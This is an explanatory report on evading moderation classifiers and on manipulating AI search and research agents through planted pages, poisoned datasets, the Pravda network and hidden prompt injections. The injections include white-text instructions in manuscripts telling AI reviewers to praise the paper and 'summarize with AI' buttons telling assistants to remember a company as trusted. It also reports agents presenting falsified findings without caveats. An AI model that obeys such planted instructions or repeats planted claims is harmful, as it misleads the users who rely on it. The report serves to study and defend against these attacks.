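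A fast appeal shortens the time an attacker can keep someone from posting, but the threat of suspension may still deter people. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told ABC that people may avoid sharing pictures of extremists even if they expect to win an appeal. If an appeal ruling also protected the post from identical complaints, Twitter would not have locked Loder's account twice over one tweet. But when moderators wrongly side with an abuser, the same protection would make it harder for the victim to complain again.

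Abusers can also appeal. In June 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a case involving threats against female journalists, in which Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The Board called for fair appeals in which users can give written reasons and people review the borderline cases first. Constantin reports that people wrongly banned by Meta's AI can often appeal only through more AI.

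SafeJournalists Network's *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* calls for a dedicated channel that gives the media priority human review. It cites the European Media Freedom Act, which requires very large platforms to give qualifying media outlets reasons and a chance to respond before restricting them. Individual activists may not qualify. Unless platforms hire more reviewers, giving priority to the media will also make other people wait longer, including some who are reporting threats.

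## Writing around moderation classifiers

Groups whose posts break a platform's rules may try to keep them up through evasion, which means changing the wording until the moderation classifier labels the posts as allowed, while keeping them understandable to the intended readers.

People also disguise content that breaks no rule. A TikTok creator who makes educational videos about sexual assault wrote the word "harassment" in one, and TikTok removed it for harassment or bullying. Videos in which the creator partly masked the word stayed up. The masking avoided a classifier error, so it wasn't evasion, but posts that do break the rules can contain the same altered word. If 900 of every 1,000 posts with a certain code word come from educators and survivors and 100 come from abusers, a platform that bans the word wrongly removes nine posts for every violation it catches.

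### Spam filters as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal treatment of evasion, which grew out of spam filtering. It studied naive Bayes, a common type of filter that adds up the evidence from each word. Words frequent in spam raise a message's score, words frequent in ordinary mail lower it, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. A spammer can change the words, but each change has a drawback.

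In most of the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units of utility for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word changed. If a message scores 6 points above the threshold and each change lowers the score by half a point, the spammer makes 12 changes for a net gain of 8. A message 12 points above the threshold would need 24 changes, which would lose more than the spammer gains by getting it through, so the spammer gives up on it.

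Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipates the spammer's best response, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of these spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing spam.

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
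|---|---|---|
| Sends messages unaltered | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

For each incoming message, the second filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have altered to produce it, and counts their probability as evidence for blocking. When the spammer added words, this filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Anticipating disguises helps honest senders because a spammer would rarely send a message without disguising it, so a slightly suspicious message with no sign of disguise is probably legitimate.

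These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Once spam was full of words typical of legitimate mail, those words no longer helped it pass the filter, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became typical of legitimate mail again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

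Spammers don't know the filter's weights, but they can send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a sender can learn this way. The sender needs to find only one version of the message that passes and is still worth sending, not reconstruct the whole filter. For filters that add up the weights of yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, they proved that a sender can find a version with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests required grows polynomially with the number of features. Determining whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, but the sender doesn't need to know this to find a version that passes.

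They tried this on two filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled by hand. In 16% of attempts against one filter and 28% against the other, the simulated sender found no word that affected the decision. In the remaining attempts, the typical solution needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the sender tried.

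A platform could easily notice one account posting 9,000 test messages, but it would have more trouble noticing 900 people who post ten each and share the results. Frequent retraining might help, because the group would have to finish its tests and use the results before the filter changed. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a sender learns about a filter is still useful after it changes.

### Coded language

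Spammers write for strangers. Many groups write mainly for one another, which makes disguise easier because members can learn a code.

In 2012 Instagram began blocking searches for some hashtags that promote eating disorders and putting warnings on others. In a 2016 study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues reported that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags, and their posts contained more references to self-harm.

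*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) is a follow-up linguistic study of more than two million Instagram posts. Altered spellings of tags became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers used the most extreme versions, and posts with more heavily altered tags received more likes.

Neither study had a similar community without restrictions for comparison, so we can't conclude that the restrictions backfired. The most committed members may just have been the most likely to adopt the new tags. Stewart and colleagues also point out that unusual spelling builds solidarity and separates a community from outsiders. Members could therefore keep changing a tag that was first respelled to avoid detection, even if Instagram stopped looking for it, because the spelling shows that they belong.

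On TikTok, people call this coded language algospeak. In the summer of 2022, researchers searched the app for 70 coded terms, contacted 198 creators who had used them, and interviewed 19. These creators posted about sex education, race, sexuality and everyday life, and most had started using codes after TikTok restricted videos that they believed followed its rules. They complained that its moderation ignored context, seemed random, missed real violations and treated marginalized groups worse. TikTok had removed one creator's diagram of a vulva while leaving explicit videos up.

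The interviews show why people who follow the rules use codes. They can't be used to estimate how many coded posts follow the rules, because the researchers excluded videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. The creators were guessing what triggers a removal. Several used a code in more than one part of a video as a precaution, and one was surprised that others thought they needed codes to discuss abortion. Some creators may therefore be using codes to avoid a rule that doesn't exist.

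Platforms also adapt to the codes. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon learns to detect simple respellings, and people then switch to new codes, images or gestures. Each switch gives honest users more to learn and may confuse the people a sex educator is trying to reach.

For Finland's 2017 municipal election, several organizations built a machine-learning model to find hate speech in candidates' social media messages. They told all the parties about the monitoring and sent flagged messages to the country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman for manual review. The results were also used to retrain the model. *Gaming algorithmic hate-speech detection* (2020), by Jesse Haapoja and colleagues, used interviews and forum discussions to study how people tried to game the model, and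 found that their strategies focused on controlling information.

That kind of evidence can't establish how many candidates changed their wording. Counting flagged messages wouldn't either, because flags fall whether the monitoring has led a candidate to give up hate speech or only to hide it in code.

### When evasion still leaves the moderator better off

Disguising a message usually means that some readers won't understand it. Suppose a post in plain language would reach 10,000 people on an unmoderated site, but the platform removes it after 500 views. A coded version stays up and gets 4,000 views, but only 1,500 of those viewers understand it. Evasion has tripled the number of people who get the message, but that number is still 85% lower than it would be without moderation. If the platform searched only for the plain wording, it would wrongly conclude that it had stopped the message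 at 500 views.

Whether the 85% reduction is a success depends on whom the rule protects. A spam rule protects strangers, so it has largely worked if the disguise makes the sales pitch unreadable to them. A threat only has to reach one person, who will probably understand the code. In communities that promote eating disorders, the members are at risk, and the likes show that the altered tags still reached an appreciative audience. Newcomers also kept arriving, so the codes didn't keep all outsiders out, although we can't tell from likes how many would have found the community through the original tags.

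A platform can also leave coded posts up but make them harder to find. When the researchers searched TikTok for the 70 terms, three of the searches returned a reminder of the rules or a helpline number instead of a list of videos. This probably helps someone in distress who searches for a coded term, but it doesn't stop the feed from recommending the same videos.

Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This is a better test than the number of removals, which falls both when evasion succeeds and when people behave better. But Meta's reviewers can count only the violations they recognize. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.06–0.07% in one quarter of 2025 and 0.09–0.11% in the next. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed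 how reviewers labelled the samples. If reviewers don't know a group's coded language, they will miss its violations and the estimate will be too low.

### What Doppelganger did after enforcement

Groups with a budget can abandon a whole campaign and start another. The best recent account is of Doppelganger, a covert Russian influence operation that Meta first reported in 2022. By late 2024 it was running huge numbers of crude ads on Meta's platforms, mostly aimed at Germany, France and Israel. Each was a short text on an image, with no link to a website. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), automated systems usually blocked the ads before anyone saw them.

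In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for more than a month. They returned in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta says it detected them before the vote. In late May the operation resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel. The organizations behind it include the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government. They had meanwhile started several smaller campaigns with more varied material.

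The table shows three of these campaigns and a separate network that freelancers probably ran for Russian clients. "Removed" combines accounts, pages and groups.

| Campaign | Removed | Accounts following its Facebook pages | Accounts following it on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency: EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | not given |
| Dialog: Armenia | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Dialog: Moldova, the US, Ukraine and Africa | 144 | 8,000 | 900 |
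| Freelancers: France and African countries | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |

Meta concludes that disruption displaces threats but rarely eliminates them, and finds the same pattern among scam centres, spyware companies and terrorist groups. It also argues that constant pressure makes influence campaigns worse and reduces their reach. The evidence for displacement is good, since Meta linked the new campaigns to the same organizations, but the evidence for reduced reach is weaker. Meta says the original campaign built no audience and hardly anyone saw its advertisements. The smaller campaigns had thousands of followers and, in Armenia's case, fictitious people with matching AI-generated photographs and videos. The operators may therefore have gained reach on Meta's platforms by changing their approach, though some followers may be fake and Meta doesn't say how many people saw the posts.

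Enforcement may not explain the timing either. Elections in Hungary and Armenia gave the operators a reason to change targets, and a month-long pause could be due to a budget or a contract. Meta can observe the change but not what the operators would have done without enforcement.

The number of accounts in a network is also a poor guide to the size of its audience. The freelancers' network had fewer accounts and pages than either of Dialog's networks but many times as many followers. It avoided Meta's rules on political advertising by paying to promote patriotic material that didn't count as political, then posting political content to the followers it had gained. An Iranian network that posed as American activists and students had just 35 accounts but about 79,400 Instagram followers, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*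 (2026).

Disruption that doesn't end an operation can still succeed if it makes each return cost more than the operators can afford. A stock of ready-made accounts makes rebuilding cheaper. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which it believes were mass-produced for use once they had aged. Such accounts also weaken defences that rely on an account's age, such as the six-month wait before people can rate Community Notes.

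All the networks in the report used generative AI in some form, but Meta identified them from their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which are harder to disguise than text. Rewording their posts would not have prevented detection. Meta takes this as a sign that these detection methods still work against AI-assisted operations. This evidence is partial, because a network that hid its behaviour well enough would not be in the report.

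### When a language model applies the policy

A conventional classifier learns a policy from labelled examples. When a new coded term appears, the company has to find posts that use it, label them and retrain the classifier. The company can instead give a language model the written policy along with each post and use it to classify whether the post breaks the policy. To cover the new term, a moderator adds a sentence to the policy, and the change can take effect the same day.

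Suppose a group spends $300 teaching its members a code that is worth $50 a day while it works. If the platform takes 30 days to respond, the group makes $1,200. If the platform responds after one day, the group loses $250. The platform can respond this quickly only once someone has noticed the code, which may take longer than retraining the classifier did. A language model may also help with noticing the code, since it can sometimes work out an unfamiliar one from context.

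Context should also help honest users. If a written policy allows discussion of harassment, a model that follows it would leave the educator's video up. If creators came to trust the model to do this, they would have less need for coded language, and those who still used it would be easier to identify.

A badly worded sentence in the policy takes effect just as fast, and on every post at once. Moderators can reduce this danger by first testing the new policy on stored posts with known correct answers, including permitted posts that use the code. They also need to defend against posts that contain instructions to the model. If the group gets the policy and the same model, it can run its tests in private, where the platform can't notice them.

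Companies have published little about how accurately language models apply policies. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a written policy as input. In one test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The model met this demanding standard less than half the time, though models have improved a lot since. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks.

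In 2026, Meta used automated enforcement based on language models to stop a terrorist organization from rebuilding its presence, and removed about 9,000 accounts and other items. It gives no error rate for that work. Meta states that all its enforcement methods together wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025.

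That percentage can be low even if many removals are wrong, because its denominator is everything people posted. If people posted 300 billion items and Meta removed 600 million of them, 200 million wrongly, the error rate would be under 0.07% of all content but a third of all removals. (These totals are invented, since Meta gives no exact ones.) The percentage also ignores missed violations, so a platform that removed nothing would have an error rate of zero.

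The rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled wrongful removals. Meta doesn't say whether a language model was involved, but the episode shows how quickly one fault in a central system can affect many users. The employees' complaints about Meta's AI in languages other than English are also relevant, because coded speech in those languages is presumably harder for the models to interpret.

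Meta has also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, and its next reports will include the results. If similar models both enforce the rules and estimate how often people break them, a code that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the figures will count posts that use it as following the rules. People who know the communities involved could check a random sample of the posts that the models passed, though they would need to keep up with the codes themselves.

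## AI answers: planted pages and hidden instructions

A group that wants to reach people through AI search has to get a language model to cite or repeat its content. Marketers call writing or placing content for this purpose generative engine optimization (GEO). It ranges from adding a useful statistic to a page to inventing a product and paying someone to write about it.

### From a question to a written answer

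A typical service turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves matching pages, ranks them by how relevant and credible they seem, and selects passages from the best ones for the model to use. A page can drop out at any step. If the service retrieves a page for half of the relevant questions, selects it half of those times, and the model uses the page's main claim in half of the remaining cases, the claim appears in one in eight answers to those questions.

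A kettle company can publish a page claiming that its kettle boils water faster than rival kettles. The claim is evidence that a language model compares with other pages and may repeat, whether or not it is true. The company can also add a sentence instructing the model to recommend the kettle. That sentence contains no information about kettles and works only if the model follows it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in content so that a language model reading it treats the text as an instruction.

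False evidence and hidden instructions need different defences. A service can in principle ignore every command on a retrieved page, because whoever wrote the page has no authority to instruct it, but ignoring every claim would defeat the purpose of searching the web.

### Getting an invented concept cited

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurement of planted evidence. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search services, four built around the English-language web and six around the Chinese one. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. The 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek, the least concentrated service, and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the most concentrated. Some services also cited their owners' sites more often than other services did. Sites belonging to Baidu,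 Wenxin's parent company, received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other services.

Many of the popular sources let almost anyone post. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 sites linked to frequent citations, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Neither the AI company nor the site controls both who may post and which posts an AI will cite.

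To test whether ordinary posts could get into AI answers, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine sites that the services already cited often. The articles covered an invented technical concept, an invented product, and an opinion in an existing debate about technology. They included distinctive phrases and figures, called markers, so that the researchers could recognize their material later. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article about the invented concept. Across all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

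The table covers only the answers each service gave from the day it first cited an article on the topic, so its percentages are higher than a publisher could expect from the start.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion in an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

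Nobody else had written about the invented concept, while the opinion competed with a lot of existing discussion. But nobody else had written about the invented product either, and its markers rarely appeared in answers. The kind of question probably matters too, because the product questions asked for comparisons and buying advice. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes. When they repeated the test with ten more invented topics, from food to entertainment, nine produced at least one citation or marker, and 28.8% of 2,100 answers repeated a marker.

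The choice of site mattered a great deal. In five matched comparisons, a single article on a frequently cited site always showed up before a similar article on a rarely cited one. The most successful rarely cited site needed 20 articles before any service picked them up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. Publishing more on one popular site also seemed to help: 20 articles got 128 citations, compared with 24 for a single article. However, each quantity was tested with a different topic, which may explain some of the increase.

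When the researchers deleted their 27 articles after eleven days, the citations fell but didn't stop. Four days later, Doubao, an assistant owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was still citing the deleted pages on the invented concept.

Businesses already sell this service. Liu and colleagues found 13 generative engine optimization (GEO) providers and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated markers that no AI service had produced before the purchase. The accounts had previously posted about unrelated trades, a pattern the publishing sites could look for.

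The purchase shows that payment can lead to a citation, but it was a single purchase from one service on a topic with no competition, so we can't infer how often such purchases succeed. Liu and colleagues also avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons, and manipulation would do the most harm and may meet the most resistance on these subjects. They designed their questions by hand because companies don't publish what users really ask, and the exact rates may have changed since the spring of 2026. They explicitly don't claim that anyone can reliably steer an arbitrary answer.

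### When every competitor optimizes

Most GEO studies rewrite one page and leave its competitors unchanged. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an answer cites a given page, giving earlier sentences more weight. With five pages per question, an unaltered page got about 20%, an equal share. Adding statistics raised that to about 23% with one of the two models tested, and a system trained to choose combinations of edits raised it to nearly 33%.

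These gains come from the other four pages' shares of the answer, so they shrink as those pages are rewritten too. Suppose each page starts with a weight of 1, a rewrite raises its weight to 1.2, and each page's share of the answer is proportional to its weight.

| Pages rewritten | Share of each rewritten page | Share of each unaltered page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 19.2% |
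| 3 | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 20.0% | – |

In this example, rewriting a page always raises its share. When three of the five pages have already been rewritten, rewriting a fourth still raises its share from 17.9% to 20.7%. But once all five owners have paid for a rewrite, each page is back at 20%. Sourirajan and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, C-SEO Bench, showed the same decline in benefit in practice. Their own system also became less effective as more competitors optimized, though more slowly than the alternatives.

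Readers could still benefit from the race if it made the pages better. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated 20 rounds of it with documents from six fields, including retail, news and debate. Each round had four stages:

1. A language model ranked the five to ten documents available for each question.
2. Software compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length and the number of statistics, and picked the five that best distinguished the winners.
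3. A second model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to resemble the winners on those five features, with orders not to invent facts.
4. Every fifth round, a third model judged the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The ranking was a reasonable stand-in for AI search. When the first model wrote answers with citations, the documents it cited had ranked above those it didn't cite in about 85% of comparisons.

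Gao and colleagues tracked the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking documents by resemblance and by quality gave the same order, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation fell in all six fields, by 0.018 to 0.107, with an average of 0.068.

The effect is small, partly because the correlation between resembling the winners and quality was weak even before anyone optimized. The correlation fell from 0.110 to 0.063 in retail and from 0.164 to 0.060 in news. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure became less informative but the documents themselves did not get noticeably worse, and in retail they improved.

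Rewriting might have weakened the correlation whatever its aim, so the researchers also ran a version in which documents moved towards randomly chosen features.

| Field | Change when copying the winners | Change when copying random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Trying to rank higher evidently caused most of the decline, although about a third of the decline in news happened without it. The control used only three runs per field. The simulation kept the ranking model fixed, while a real company would probably change it. The simulation also gave authors clearer information about what ranks well than they usually have. On the other hand, the simulated authors were honest, while real competitors can invent statistics.

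### False data for research agents

Planted evidence can also be data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested AI agents that do research on their own, finding datasets, analysing them and writing up the results. The researchers altered copies of real datasets on five subjects, such as the safety of driverless cars and discrimination in hiring, to support a false conclusion. They added a misleading description and placed the copies in online repositories. To avoid misleading anyone else, they kept the copies private but made them look public to the agents.

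Researchers ran 450 trials with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The requests named a research topic but no dataset. The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of trials, and in just under 50% the final report presented the false finding without a caveat. That rate was lowest for OpenAI's agent (31%) and highest for Google's (62%). The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of trials.

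Data altered to deny a real effect worked about as well as data altered to exaggerate one. Agents that found both the genuine dataset and the altered copy sometimes criticized the genuine one's methods. Some agents described the altered data as coming from a pre-registered study (one whose plan was filed in advance), though the files contained no such claim. Instructing agents to be more critical reduced the number of false reports, but mainly because they then retrieved different datasets; they did not get better at recognizing the altered ones.

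Nobody has yet been caught doing this outside an experiment. An attacker would also have to get the dataset noticed among many others, much as a marketer has to get a page to rank. But a company that wanted to cast doubt on a finding could cite the agents' reports as independent studies, without having to corrupt any scientists.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a set of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers disagree about whether the network deliberately shapes what chatbots say or only appears in their answers when few other sources are available.

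The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots instead of human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group calls this tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with claims so that language models absorb them in training or find them in a search. The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A copy of its report in the AI Incident Database quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, as telling Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

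*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a different conclusion after testing ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The study attributes these cases to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. It also criticizes NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

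The study's main evidence is which prompts led to citations of Pravda sites. All 34 answers that cited them were responses to NewsGuard's five prompts or to five others that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of prompts.

This is good evidence that people asking ordinary questions in 2025 rarely encountered the network, but weaker evidence about what the operators intended. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots with little effort would choose subjects that nobody else covers, and Liu and colleagues had their greatest success with such a subject. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Lawfare suggests that some failures are side effects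 of widely copied stories, while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The study itself accepts that someone can create a data void on purpose.

The evidence of intent is circumstantial, mainly the network's enormous output and its apparent lack of interest in human readers. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the network's operators had adopted it.

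Neither test settles whether the network has affected what models learn in training. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim, but only four of these used a Pravda link as support. The citations don't show whether the model learned the other 17 claims in training, found them on another site or made them up. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines the training route by tracking what happens to text that outsiders add to ordinary websites when developers extract it and apply quality filters. It concludes that the methods people use to manipulate social media can also influence models in this way. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's sites from their training data while the dispute was still open.

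### Text that a model obeys

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a program that looks up customers in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next.

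Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give them different levels of authority. But the model learned to follow the markers from examples, and unusual text can make it disregard them. Training models to ignore all instructions in documents would make them less useful, because people often want an assistant to follow a recipe on a web page or do what a colleague asks in an email. A model may not be able to tell from a sentence's wording whether it is a legitimate instruction, because that depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted.

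In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research manuscripts, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, that told AI tools to review the paper positively. The researchers who added them used white lettering or tiny fonts to hide them from human readers. They were counting on reviewers who paste a manuscript into a chatbot, which some conferences forbid.

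One professor defended the hidden instructions as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI. That defense would be more convincing if they had asked for something harmless and recognizable, such as an odd phrase that an editor could look for. A request for praise helps the author whenever it works, and exposes nobody unless someone happens to find it. Nikkei Asia counted manuscripts, so its report doesn't establish how many reviews the instructions changed.

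Companies have also hidden instructions to customers' AI assistants behind website buttons. In February 2026 Microsoft described buttons that offer to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt, which asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant stored this in its memory, one click could affect advice the person asked for weeks later. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies within two months, but this count doesn't measure how often they changed a recommendation.

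An assistant that treats retrieved pages as untrusted may still trust the prompt in one of these links, because it arrives as though the user had typed it. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a position paper that cites Microsoft's post, argues that governance of GEO should focus partly on disclosure. For these links, the simplest disclosure would be to show people the full prompt before the assistant runs it.

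### Google's rule and the trouble with enforcing it

Google's spam policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) describes the change as a clarification that the policies cover all of Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it adds no new rules. The existing rules already banned white text on a white background, the trick the manuscript authors used.

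Google doesn't object to GEO as such. The same month, Google (2026) announced a guide to optimizing websites for its AI features, which recommends original content and corrects common misconceptions about GEO. Google makes much the same distinction between acceptable and prohibited optimization in ordinary search. The policy doesn't cover other companies' AI services.

A rule that punishes sites works best when the manipulator owns the site. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) uses research from Cornell Tech to explain why enforcement at the source is difficult. For that research, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and compile the results into a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source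 agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same few pages kept coming up however the question was worded.

The researchers simulated someone adding about 13 words to one of these pages to promote an invented business or product. They inserted the words into the search results before the results reached the agent, so the real page never changed.

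| Agent | Reports for which the altered page came up | Of those, reports naming the invented entity | All reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

In another test, the agent received whole discussion threads, and the added text made up less than 4% of what it retrieved. It still named the invented entity in 30–53% of the reports for which it retrieved an altered thread. Results varied widely by subject. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance company but recommended an invented cryptocurrency much less often, and one of the three agents never mentioned the cryptocurrency.

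All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, so a stronger model might be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't test the attack on commercial agents without posting false information on the real web, so they counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so exposure depends heavily on how a company designs its agent.

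After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already planting such text, and changed their moderation. Zhang and colleagues then asked one agent 460 questions about supplements. With text planted on a single page, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

Google can't sensibly remove Reddit from its results because of one comment, and its site reputation policy lists forums as acceptable. Penalizing a forum for planted comments would also let saboteurs harm it. Site owners had a similar fear when Google began to punish bad links. Google could ignore the individual comment instead, but a restaurant recommendation looks the same whether a satisfied customer or a marketer wrote it. Moderators have the same problem, and most of them are volunteers.

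### Auditing sources and filtering instructions

Zhang and colleagues examined several defences that the company running the agent could use. The bluntest is to block user-written sites altogether. This stopped the attack through those sites, and the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still describe blocking as harmful to quality, because the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. This harm is plausible for questions such as how to cancel a subscription, where other customers may know more than any official source. Blocking looks much easier to justify for medical questions.

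Automatic filters did poorly. One common method flags text that a language model scores as unlikely, because earlier attacks relied on garbled strings of words. The planted sentences were slightly more predictable than genuine comments, so the filter would have removed genuine comments instead. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, since a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another.

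Another option is to have a language model check each page for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking every page would increase an agent's model calls by 33–61%, while checking only user-written pages would increase them by 7–11%. They didn't measure how many planted passages such a check would catch. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a version in which the model sorts sources into three groups before it writes: those it may use as evidence, suspicious ones it may use only as a fallback, and those it must not cite.

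Auditing worked best in the experiment with altered datasets. Agents told to behave like rigorous, sceptical scientists still presented a false conclusion without a caveat in 17% of trials. Gyevnár and colleagues then added a five-part audit. The agent looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked signs of use such as downloads, searched for statistical anomalies, compared the data with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have tampered with it. In 150 trials with the audit, no agent presented the false finding without a caveat, and agents detected the manipulation in 77% of trials.

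The most informative checks were comparing the data with other datasets and searching for anomalies. An attacker who knew about the audit could easily remove impossible values. Making the data agree with every related dataset would be much harder, because the attacker wants the data to support a different conclusion. But a genuine discovery may also disagree with earlier data, and a new dataset has no citing papers and few downloads. A strict audit could therefore make agents ignore good research by unknown scientists. An audit would also help less with a restaurant tip, since there may be no second source to compare it with.

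Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much one site can contribute to an answer, and watching for groups of similar posts that appear together and attract citations within hours. They haven't tested either idea. A per-site limit would have done little against their $14 vendor, who spread the posts over five sites. But 13 posts on one obscure subject within half an hour should be fairly easy to notice.

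None of this deals with hidden instructions, which can sit on an honest and accurate page. Injection filters look for text that seems to address the model and remove it before the model reads the page. They can catch crude cases, but they may also remove legitimate text, such as an example quoted in an article about prompt injection. Attackers can also reword their instructions until they pass, as spammers do. A company can also compare the text a model receives with what a person would see on the page, which would expose white lettering. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported testing 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although many of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

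Developers can also limit what happens when a filter fails. An assistant doesn't need the ability to change its long-term memory while reading web pages. If it needed the user's approval before remembering a company as a trusted source, a link like those Microsoft found could still bias a summary but couldn't secretly influence later conversations.

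## Does keeping the rule secret help?

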